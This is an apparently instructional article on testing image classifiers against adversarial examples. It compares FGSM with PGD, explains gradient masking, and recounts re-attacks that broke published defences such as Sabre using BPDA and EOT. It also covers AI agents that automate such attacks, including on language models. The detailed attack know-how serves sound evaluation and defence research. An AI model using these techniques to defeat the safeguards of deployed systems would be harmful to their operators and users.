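*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found almost no benefit from restarts on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of its models scored 43.46% with one start and 43.43% with ten. As with steps, a tester has to keep adding restarts until the result stops changing. Step size can also be a problem, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off before reaching the highest loss, according to *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020).

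### Networks that learned to pass

The clearest evidence against FGSM as a test comes from networks trained on FGSM images. In adversarial training, developers attack the current model at every training step and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. The results below, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, are for a wide network on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε equal to 8 of 255 colour levels.

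| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A tester who used only FGSM would choose the second network by a margin of 39 percentage points. Under PGD, that network is the least accurate of the three, below even the unprotected network. A narrower network trained on FGSM images showed a similar drop, from 90.9% accuracy under FGSM to 0.0% under PGD.

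The FGSM result for the second network should make a tester suspicious even without a PGD result. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged and stay within the budget, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under FGSM is 4.8 points higher than accuracy on unaltered images, so the attack made some images easier to classify, as the step to +1 did in the worked example.

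Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. They also note that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD and is then a reasonable attack to train on.

### Gradient masking

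Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, give a second explanation for the high scores. Training on one-step attacks rewards a model for low loss on the images the attack produces. The model can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no harmful images remain within ε. It can also achieve it by developing a loss surface that curves sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction and the attack produces harmless images. This second outcome is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although harmful inputs still exist.

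To see which of the two had happened, Tramèr and colleagues tested an ordinary version of the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and a version that other researchers had trained on one-step attacks. They used a close relative of FGSM that steps towards the label the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates, so higher figures mean stronger attacks. ε is 16/256 throughout.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained on one-step attacks |
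|---|---|---|
| none | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| one step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| one step computed on another model, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained model appears almost immune under the one-step test, with an error rate less than five points higher than on unaltered images. Adding a random step of half the budget before the gradient step raises the error rate to 64.8%. In the worked example, a random step of that size would land at −0.5 or +0.5, and one more step of the same length from −0.5 reaches the error at −1.

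In the last two rows, a random step followed by a gradient step did more damage to the trained model than two gradient steps did, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The gradients were larger on average in the trained model than in the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so a tester who only checks for gradients near zero would miss this kind of masking.

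Perturbations computed on Inception v4 also caused more errors in the trained model than perturbations computed on the model itself. An attacker with full access can also use transferred perturbations, so a white-box attack that causes fewer errors than a transferred one has missed harmful inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a smaller effect in 2014, when their FGSM-trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images computed on itself and 19.6% of those computed on the original network.

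Tramèr and colleagues then trained models on perturbations from other, fixed models, whose gradients the training could not distort. On the ordinary Inception v3, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a longer search reached. That figure was 7% for the model trained on its own one-step attacks, but 13% and 18% for two models trained the new way, which supports their account of the cause. The new models resisted transferred attacks much better, but still failed against iterative white-box attacks.

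A stronger one-step attack also gives weak assurance once models are trained on it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM with a random first step, and its accuracy was above 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

PGD also follows gradients, so masking can distort its results too. A later version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues reports that PGD greatly overestimated their MNIST network's robustness to ℓ2 changes, and that an attack that uses no gradients showed the network to be much less robust. Mądry and colleagues suspect that filters in the network's first layer, which had learned to turn pixels on or off at a threshold, were hiding the gradient. A tester who suspects masking should therefore add attacks that don't rely on the model's own gradients, instead of only giving PGD more steps.

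### Sudden collapse during training

Developers kept trying to train on FGSM because it costs much less than training on PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it can work if each attack starts from a random point within the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in this way at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. Their best-known variants differ very little in procedure:

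| FGSM training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| start at zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish the networks that failed completely from the robust ones. The network with the highest ordinary accuracy has no robustness.

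Wong and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden drop to 0% in accuracy under PGD during training. They tested a small batch of training images with PGD and stopped training when accuracy fell. With this check, the version of FGSM training that starts each perturbation at zero produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy, though its ordinary accuracy was only 71.14%. Testing with FGSM could not have revealed the drop. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the two attacks over the course of one-step training and finds that they raise the loss by similar amounts at first, but that the gap becomes large later as the loss surface curves and masks the gradient. FGSM scores can therefore be roughly right early in training and badly wrong by the end of the same run.

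Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that FGSM from zero changes each value by either nothing or the full ε, so the network is never trained on the changes in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers the simpler explanation that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. That fits the collapse at a step of 16/255. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start lets training recover when a collapse begins. In its experiment, a network trained without the random start stayed robust when training switched to PGD for a few batches at each collapse.

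Whichever explanation is right, a random start gives limited protection. With a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, against 30.65% for training on PGD. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. A developer who reuses a recipe that worked before, but trains for longer or allows larger changes, could therefore end up with a network that has no robustness, so they need to test the finished network with PGD.

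One-step training does not always produce false robustness. Wong and colleagues used formal verification to calculate the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, the FGSM-trained network scored 97.53% under PGD, and its exact robust accuracy was 96.8%. The PGD-trained network was almost identical, at 97.66% and 96.7%. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point in both cases, but exact verification was too slow for larger networks or for ε = 0.3.

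### What a pass and a failure prove

If FGSM makes a model misclassify an image, that proves, as it would with any other attack, that the model is not robust on that image at the ε tested or at any larger ε under the same norm. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. The misclassification does not show whether a smaller change would have been enough, or whether an attacker without access to the gradient would find the same image.

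FGSM tests only one point in the allowed region around each image. For a linear model, this is the worst point, so a correct label there proves that the model is robust on that image. For any other model, it proves only that this particular change doesn't cause an error. If ε is very small and the model has no defences against attacks, a correct label is also some evidence about the rest of the region, because the loss is often nearly linear there. It is very weak evidence if the model was trained on FGSM or has another defence, because a model with masked gradients can get the same score as a robust one.

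Testing with FGSM alone can even give a higher accuracy than any model could achieve against the strongest attack allowed. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper in which Shaham, Yamada and Negahban used only FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by that much can turn every image into the same plain grey square. The model must then give the same answer for all of them, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

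FGSM is useful for finding failures with little computation. It needs one gradient per image, whereas the PGD test by Wong and colleagues needs up to 500 (50 steps from each of ten starts). A developer can run FGSM after every change to a model as a smoke test, a quick check for obvious faults before the slower tests begin. If an unprotected image classifier loses almost no accuracy at a large ε, the attack code probably has a bug. FGSM images also transfer well between models. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, they fooled other models more often than images from iterative attacks did, so FGSM on a substitute model is a sensible part of a black-box test.

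Testers can also use FGSM to check PGD. Carlini and colleagues say that an iterative attack should always do better than a one-step attack, and is probably faulty if it doesn't. The designers of Sabre, a defence retested in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), objected that this holds only if the attack leaves already misclassified images alone. Testers can avoid that problem by keeping the most harmful version of each image found at any step.

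### Two tests from 2026

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) uses FGSM as the "primary gradient-based robustness test" in an audit of models that predict medical outcomes. The study tests whether AI agents can carry out a written audit without help, and two of the three agents completed all 18 of their runs. FGSM suits this purpose because it is short enough to describe in a specification and gives a result that a program can check.

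FGSM is less suitable for judging the medical models. The audit's hardened models were trained on FGSM perturbations and then scored with FGSM, the same combination that gave 95.1% on CIFAR-10 for a network with no robustness. The audit reduces the risk of overstating robustness in two ways. Its agents compute gradients on a surrogate, a separate model that imitates the target, so gradient masking in the target matters less. Its combined score also includes a simplified attack that uses only the target's output labels. But if the surrogate imitates the target poorly, FGSM would also fail, and the hardened model would look safer than it is. Running PGD on the same surrogate and transferring the results to the target would add a further check with little extra compute.

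Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran both attacks on a small MNIST network with no defence, which makes the drawback of relying on FGSM easy to see.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
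| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

Neither FGSM nor PGD has much effect at the smallest ε, and both cause nearly every input to be misclassified at the largest. At values in between, FGSM misses many errors that PGD finds. At ε = 0.15, accuracy under FGSM is almost twice the accuracy under PGD.

The PGD figures may still be too high. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, so the search could move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its random start. The allowed range is 2ε wide, which is 0.3 when ε is 0.15, so some searches could not have reached the far end. Mądry and colleagues avoided this in their tests across different budgets by using 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which add up to 2.5ε.

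Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack at ε = 0.15 with five different random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. Accuracy was stable across runs, but the runs may have fooled the model on different images, so the share of images classified correctly in all five could be well below 32.36%.

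## Published defences that failed when tested again

PGD can also overestimate robustness, especially when a defence disturbs the gradients it follows. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly re-attacked published defences for image classifiers within the original perturbation budgets and brought accuracy far below the published figures. The budgets were unchanged, so the lower accuracy came from better searches for adversarial examples.

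### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

The networks trained on FGSM had learned to produce gradients that misled the attack, whereas these seven defences masked their gradients because of how they were built, sometimes without their designers intending it. Some contained a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others changed the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed on one random draw was a poor guide to the next. A few passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost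 nothing or grew too large to use.

Rounding shows how an attacker can get past the missing slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and it is still 0.4 after a tiny change, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet an attacker with ε = 0.031 can raise the pixel to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5. Athalye and colleagues' technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the image through the real rounding step but ignores that step when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding and f the classifier,

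gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

The gradient estimate is slightly wrong at each step, but it is good enough to find adversarial images over many steps. Against randomised defences, the researchers averaged the gradient over several random draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on re-test |
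|---|---|---|
| thermometer encoding (pixels as strings of 0s and 1s) | 50% | 0% |
| thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| image transformations, such as dropping and restoring pixels | over 60% | 0% |
| random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones) | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT made such an attack practical.

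When re-tested, thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy, in line with the original claims for that method. The original thermometer encoding paper contained a warning sign, since adversarial images computed on another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack had left it at 80%.

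### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

Researchers responded by testing more defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and found all of them weaker than claimed, although ten had already been through some adaptive test.

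The results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where ε was 0.01.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
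| asymmetrical adversarial training, with a separate classifier | 30% | 11% |
| asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

The attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the testers had the right tools but used them badly, and the individual cases support this conclusion.

The diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree in their less likely predictions, appeared robust mostly because the attack used to test it stopped too early. The original evaluation used PGD with 10 steps of ε/10, too few to cross the whole allowed range. Making the steps three times larger cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 to 10%. Repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, removed the remaining accuracy.

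Other tests used attacks with the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class, and in its simpler form the class with the highest detector score wins. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the wrong ones score 3 and 1. An attack that adds 4 to every score raises the highest wrong score from 3 to 7, but the right class still wins with 9. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others.

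An attack with the wrong goal also made one detector look effective. The detector flagged images whose class scores changed abnormally with added noise, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD pushes a model towards extreme confidence in the wrong answer, which is what this method detects. A new attack instead gave each altered image class scores like those of an ordinary image from another class. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

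In several of the original tests, the attack ignored part of the defence. One defence compressed images to protect against changes to a few pixels, but its designers tested it with images computed to fool the network without the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and network together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network. ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, and the original attack followed the gradient from a single random draw. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws accounts for the fall in accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%.

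The remaining errors concerned the gradient. k-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes the loss jump when the image changes slightly, so the gradient at any one point is useless. Averaging over 20,000 nearby points restored a useful direction. The implementation of the error-correcting codes defence took logarithms and exponentials in a sequence that should have cancelled out but produced unstable gradients.

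Training on an inadequate attack also makes a model less robust, as it did with FGSM. ME-Net with adversarial training scored 32%, while the same kind of network scores over 40% with adversarial training but without ME-Net.

These counts do not give a failure rate for defences in general. The 2018 study covered every paper of a certain kind at one conference, but the thirteen defences in the 2020 study were chosen to illustrate different ideas. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of these ideas may still have merit. For instance, ME-Net's network kept about 10% accuracy even without the pixel-dropping step, although it had not been trained on attacks.

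### Sanity checks and what they reveal

Many of these errors show up in the published numbers. In their 2019 testing guide, Carlini and colleagues list checks that compare attacks with one another, each based on a simple argument about which attack should do better.

| Check | Why it should hold | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| many steps beat one step | a longer search can correct its direction | steps that are too large, a bug, or a search stuck in a dip |
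| a larger ε never lowers the success rate | the larger region contains the whole smaller one | a flawed search |
| a very large ε drives accuracy to chance | the attacker can erase the picture | an attack that is also unreliable at small ε |
| gradient attacks beat gradient-free attacks and random noise | an attacker who has the gradient can ignore it | masked gradients |
| doubling the steps changes nothing | a finished search has nothing left to gain | a search that stopped too early |

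When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ε = 0.5 can turn every image plain grey, yet the designers of the error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. They took the fall in accuracy as ε rose to 0.5 as evidence against gradient masking, but the remaining 40% showed that their attack was failing.

Gradient-free attacks come in two main forms. Some estimate the gradient by comparing the model's confidence on slightly different images. Others use only the final label, which takes many more queries but is harder for a defence to disrupt by accident. Both tend to do badly against defences that use randomness, so their failure there is weak evidence that the model is robust. The guide suggests testing random noise with a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. If noise finds an error that PGD missed, the tester should examine that image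 to find out why.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. At ε = 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but the guide cites a case that needed a million.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test. A completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, while PGD training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all. They ask readers not to follow the list mechanically.

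The checks can only detect disagreement between attacks, so if every attack shares the same mistake, the results will look consistent. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". They found that the attack's objective was faulty by reading its definition and asking whether a higher value always meant a more successful attack.

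### Sabre

Sabre is a filter that cleans images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. Sabre failed when Nicholas Carlini retested it in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

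Sabre's published results failed several of the checks. Accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. At ε = 0.5, where no model can do better than guessing, reported accuracy was about 92.66%. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

The comparison with earlier work was also wrong. For a PGD-trained network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the Sabre paper reported about 30% accuracy, whereas Carlini puts the correct figure at over 90%. Diallo and Patras replied that they had trained the network on a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. This may explain the difference, but it also means they compared Sabre with an unusually weak version of its main competitor.

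Sabre's developers had not run an adaptive attack either. They said they had understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

Sabre scored highly because its test code misused BPDA, replacing the filter's already useful gradient with a cruder estimate. Carlini changed one line to remove the replacement, and accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5% with 7 attack steps and to 0% with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 0% at the original budget. Diallo and Patras accepted this result but changed the code, and this sequence repeated three more times.

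| Version | Problem | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | BPDA hid a useful gradient | removed BPDA | 0% accuracy |
| second | a new rounding step had a slope pointing the wrong way | added BPDA for that step | 0% on CIFAR-10; on MNIST the attack succeeded 21% of the time |
| third | another rounding step had zero slope | ignored the step during the search | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
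| fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100%, for unknown reasons | reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

The second CIFAR-10 result is for a network that Carlini trained himself with Sabre's code, because Sabre's designers had not yet released their trained network. On MNIST, the second version of Sabre rounded every pixel to black or white, which gives some real protection. However, an earlier paper had reported that attacks succeeded only 13% of the time against rounding alone, so Sabre seems to have weakened that protection.

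In their reply, Diallo and Patras defended most of their original results. They said accuracy was higher under attack because ordinary images also contain noise and the filter acts more strongly when it detects more of it. They accepted the theoretical limit at ε = 0.5 but said that an attack might not find the images in question. That is true, but it means the 92.66% measured the weakness of the attack. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can choose not to use it.

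The two sides never resolved their dispute over the fourth version. Carlini sent its designers a set of altered images so they could check his result, but he says they were unwilling to.

### The cost of testing again

Carlini changed only a few lines of Sabre's code, but finding the right lines takes expert knowledge, and much of the work comes before the attack. In the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. At the time, only four of the papers had complete source code available. Some defences are also very slow to run. Tramèr and colleagues did not test one adversarially trained version of ME-Net because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. They also stopped attacking mixup inference early, so its 43.9% could probably fall further.

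Researchers have little incentive to retest published defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that ten papers proposing defences were published for every paper that retested existing ones.

Adaptive tests are also hard to standardise, because each defence needs its own attack. If one defence keeps 37% accuracy and another 15%, the first may be more robust, or its tester may have designed a weaker attack. Failing to find a successful attack does not prove that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues believed that better attacks would not lower their 37% figure much further, because using 200 steps and ten restarts reduced accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the defence was so simple that masked gradients were unlikely. They still describe this as a judgement based on experiment.

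*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, though it takes a lot of computation for large models and does not transfer between threat models. Language-model defences have also failed when tested again, as earlier defences did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 defences whose designers had reported rates near zero.

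### Automated re-tests

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Two of them later helped to test this with AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and reacts to the results. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Of 211 papers with suitable code, they could get the code working for only 46, which shows how hard old defences are to revive.

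An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. Scoring only requires running the defended model on the altered images. The researchers counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level, a more lenient standard than the human re-tests used.

The agent had to work in four stages. The best one on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

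| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| run the defence correctly | 31 |
| obtain a usable gradient | 22 |
| make FGSM work | 13 |
| make PGD work | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Twenty attempts failed before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. But when PGD failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right correction. Finding it is the part of the job that most needs an expert.

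Results on simplified code were misleading about the agents' ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only six of the 51 research implementations, while the newer model broke 13 exercises and 11 research implementations. Running the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even an agent that succeeds one time in five could be worth running before an expert starts work. If the agent fails, the developer learns very little about the defence.

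Agents have improved a lot since these tests. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods under a fixed computing budget. They did much worse without access to the code of those earlier methods, so they were mainly improving on attacks that people had already invented.

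## Choosing the perturbation budget: 8/255 for images, similarity thresholds for text

The re-tests of published defences used the original perturbation budgets, so they do not show whether those budgets were well chosen. If ε is too low, a model can pass the test but fail against changes any attacker could make. If ε is too high, an attack can alter a picture of a cat so much that people would no longer call it a cat, and the test then counts an answer that may be right as an error.

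For images, researchers mostly use a handful of customary values. The table gives them for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | – | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

The MNIST value comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Adversarial Frontiers* lists the others as the reference budgets for AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On MNIST the attacker may change a pixel's value by about 76 of 255 levels, nearly ten times as much as on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit through noise of that size, whereas noise of 0.2 (51 levels) makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

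### Where the numbers came from

The 8/255 budget appears to have spread with PGD training. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017 to train and test their CIFAR-10 networks. They wanted the allowed changes to reflect what looks similar to a person. They chose the ℓ∞ norm because earlier work had treated it as a natural measure, but they also called for research into better measures of similarity. The main text of their paper gives no reason for choosing eight intensity levels instead of four or twelve.

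*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) followed the same training method but used a smaller CIFAR-10 limit of 4/255, and 0.314 for ℓ2. By 2026, 8/255 had become customary. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, keeps it because it is "similar to all previous works". It lowers the limit only for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST, to 3/255, so that the attack does not change an image's true class.

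The MNIST value of 0.3 may partly reflect the limits of the training method. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the same network at limits from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that training failed above 0.3. It attributed the failure to the distortion, which is plainly visible at such sizes. But a later defence was mathematically proven to achieve 87% accuracy at 0.4, so the task itself does not impose a limit of 0.3.

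Some ℓ2 limits come from scaling by image size. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) calls 0.5 "relatively standard" on CIFAR-10 and sets its other limits roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of values in an image. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit grows by a factor of 7, to 3.5. This keeps the typical change per colour value at about 2.3 levels. The paper used 3.5 for a reduced version of ImageNet and 3, now the customary figure, for the full dataset.

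The paper did not tune these values, because of the computation required, and reports that doubling the CIFAR-10 limit made almost no difference to its results. But those results were generated images. Robust accuracy is likely to be more sensitive to the limit, since it can only stay the same or fall as ε grows.

### Budgets in different norms do not nest

A tester might hope that a model which withstands one of the customary budgets also withstands the others. For a change δ to an input with n values, the norms are related by

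‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞  and  ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂

The left-hand sides are equal when only one value changes, and the right-hand sides when every value changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so the two extremes are far apart. The table compares five possible changes with the CIFAR-10 limits of 12, 0.5 and 8/255.

| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Budgets it fits |
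|---|---|---|---|---|
| every value by 8 levels | 96.4 | 1.74 | 8/255 | ℓ∞ only |
| every value by 2.3 levels | 27.7 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
| every value by just under one level | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 | all three |
| one value by half its range | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ℓ1 and ℓ2 |
| twelve values from black to full brightness | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | ℓ1 only |

An attack that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget therefore reaches about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget and eight times the ℓ1 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by 127 levels, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

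Enlarging one budget until it contains the other does not help much. An ℓ∞ test needs a limit of 0.5 to cover every ℓ2 change of 0.5, and at that limit the attacker can turn any image entirely grey. An ℓ2 test needs a limit of 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and that limit also allows many changes outside the ℓ∞ budget.

The mismatch is greater on ImageNet. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ1 size of about 2,360, against a limit of 40. Spread evenly, the ℓ1 budget would move each value by less than a tenth of a level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store. An attacker who has to save the image in such a file could instead change about 10,200 of the 150,528 values by one level each.

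These differences also determine what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Finding adversarial images with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 would be useful research, but it would not refute the claim, because such changes can exceed the ℓ2 limit. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

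### Does the true label survive?

A small-perturbation test assumes that no allowed change alters the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn this assumption into a quantity. For an input x, they define

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which people give x + δ a different label

An ε below ε*(x) is safe for the input x, and an ε below the smallest ε*(x) in the test set is safe for every input in the set. But ε*(x) depends on human judgement, so no program can compute it exactly.

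In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images. The table shows the smallest such distance they found between training images.

| Dataset | Usual ε, according to the study | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
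| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

To see why half the distance matters, suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier picks the class of the image nearest to the input. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the original is still less than r away, while every image of another class is more than r away, so the classifier still gives the original label. Since each ε in the table is below half the distance, Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets. For MNIST, the same argument would hold even at ε = 0.3.

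The result rules out the possibility that the same altered image would have to carry two labels, but it does not show that people would agree with the label. The distances are only between images in the dataset, and many uncollected images lie between them. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 is also easy to reach, because only one colour value has to differ by that much.

Class separation is not a good guide for training either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that, on a two-dimensional dataset, the training limit that gave the best overall accuracy was about twice the limit suggested by class separation. On CIFAR-10, it was less than a fifth of that limit.

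#### Changing a digit within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues looked for images that one would miss by measuring only the distances between dataset members. For each MNIST digit, their program took training images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed. They did this for 100 digits in each norm and asked people to label the results. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

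| Images | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0 attack | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

With 100 images, the 21% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 30%. It is also a lower bound on the share of digits whose label can change within the budget, since a better search might succeed on more. The jump from 37% to 88% when people made the changes by hand shows how much the program missed. So at the usual limit of 0.3, roughly a fifth or more of the digits have a neighbour that people read as a different digit, although the class distances suggested there were none.

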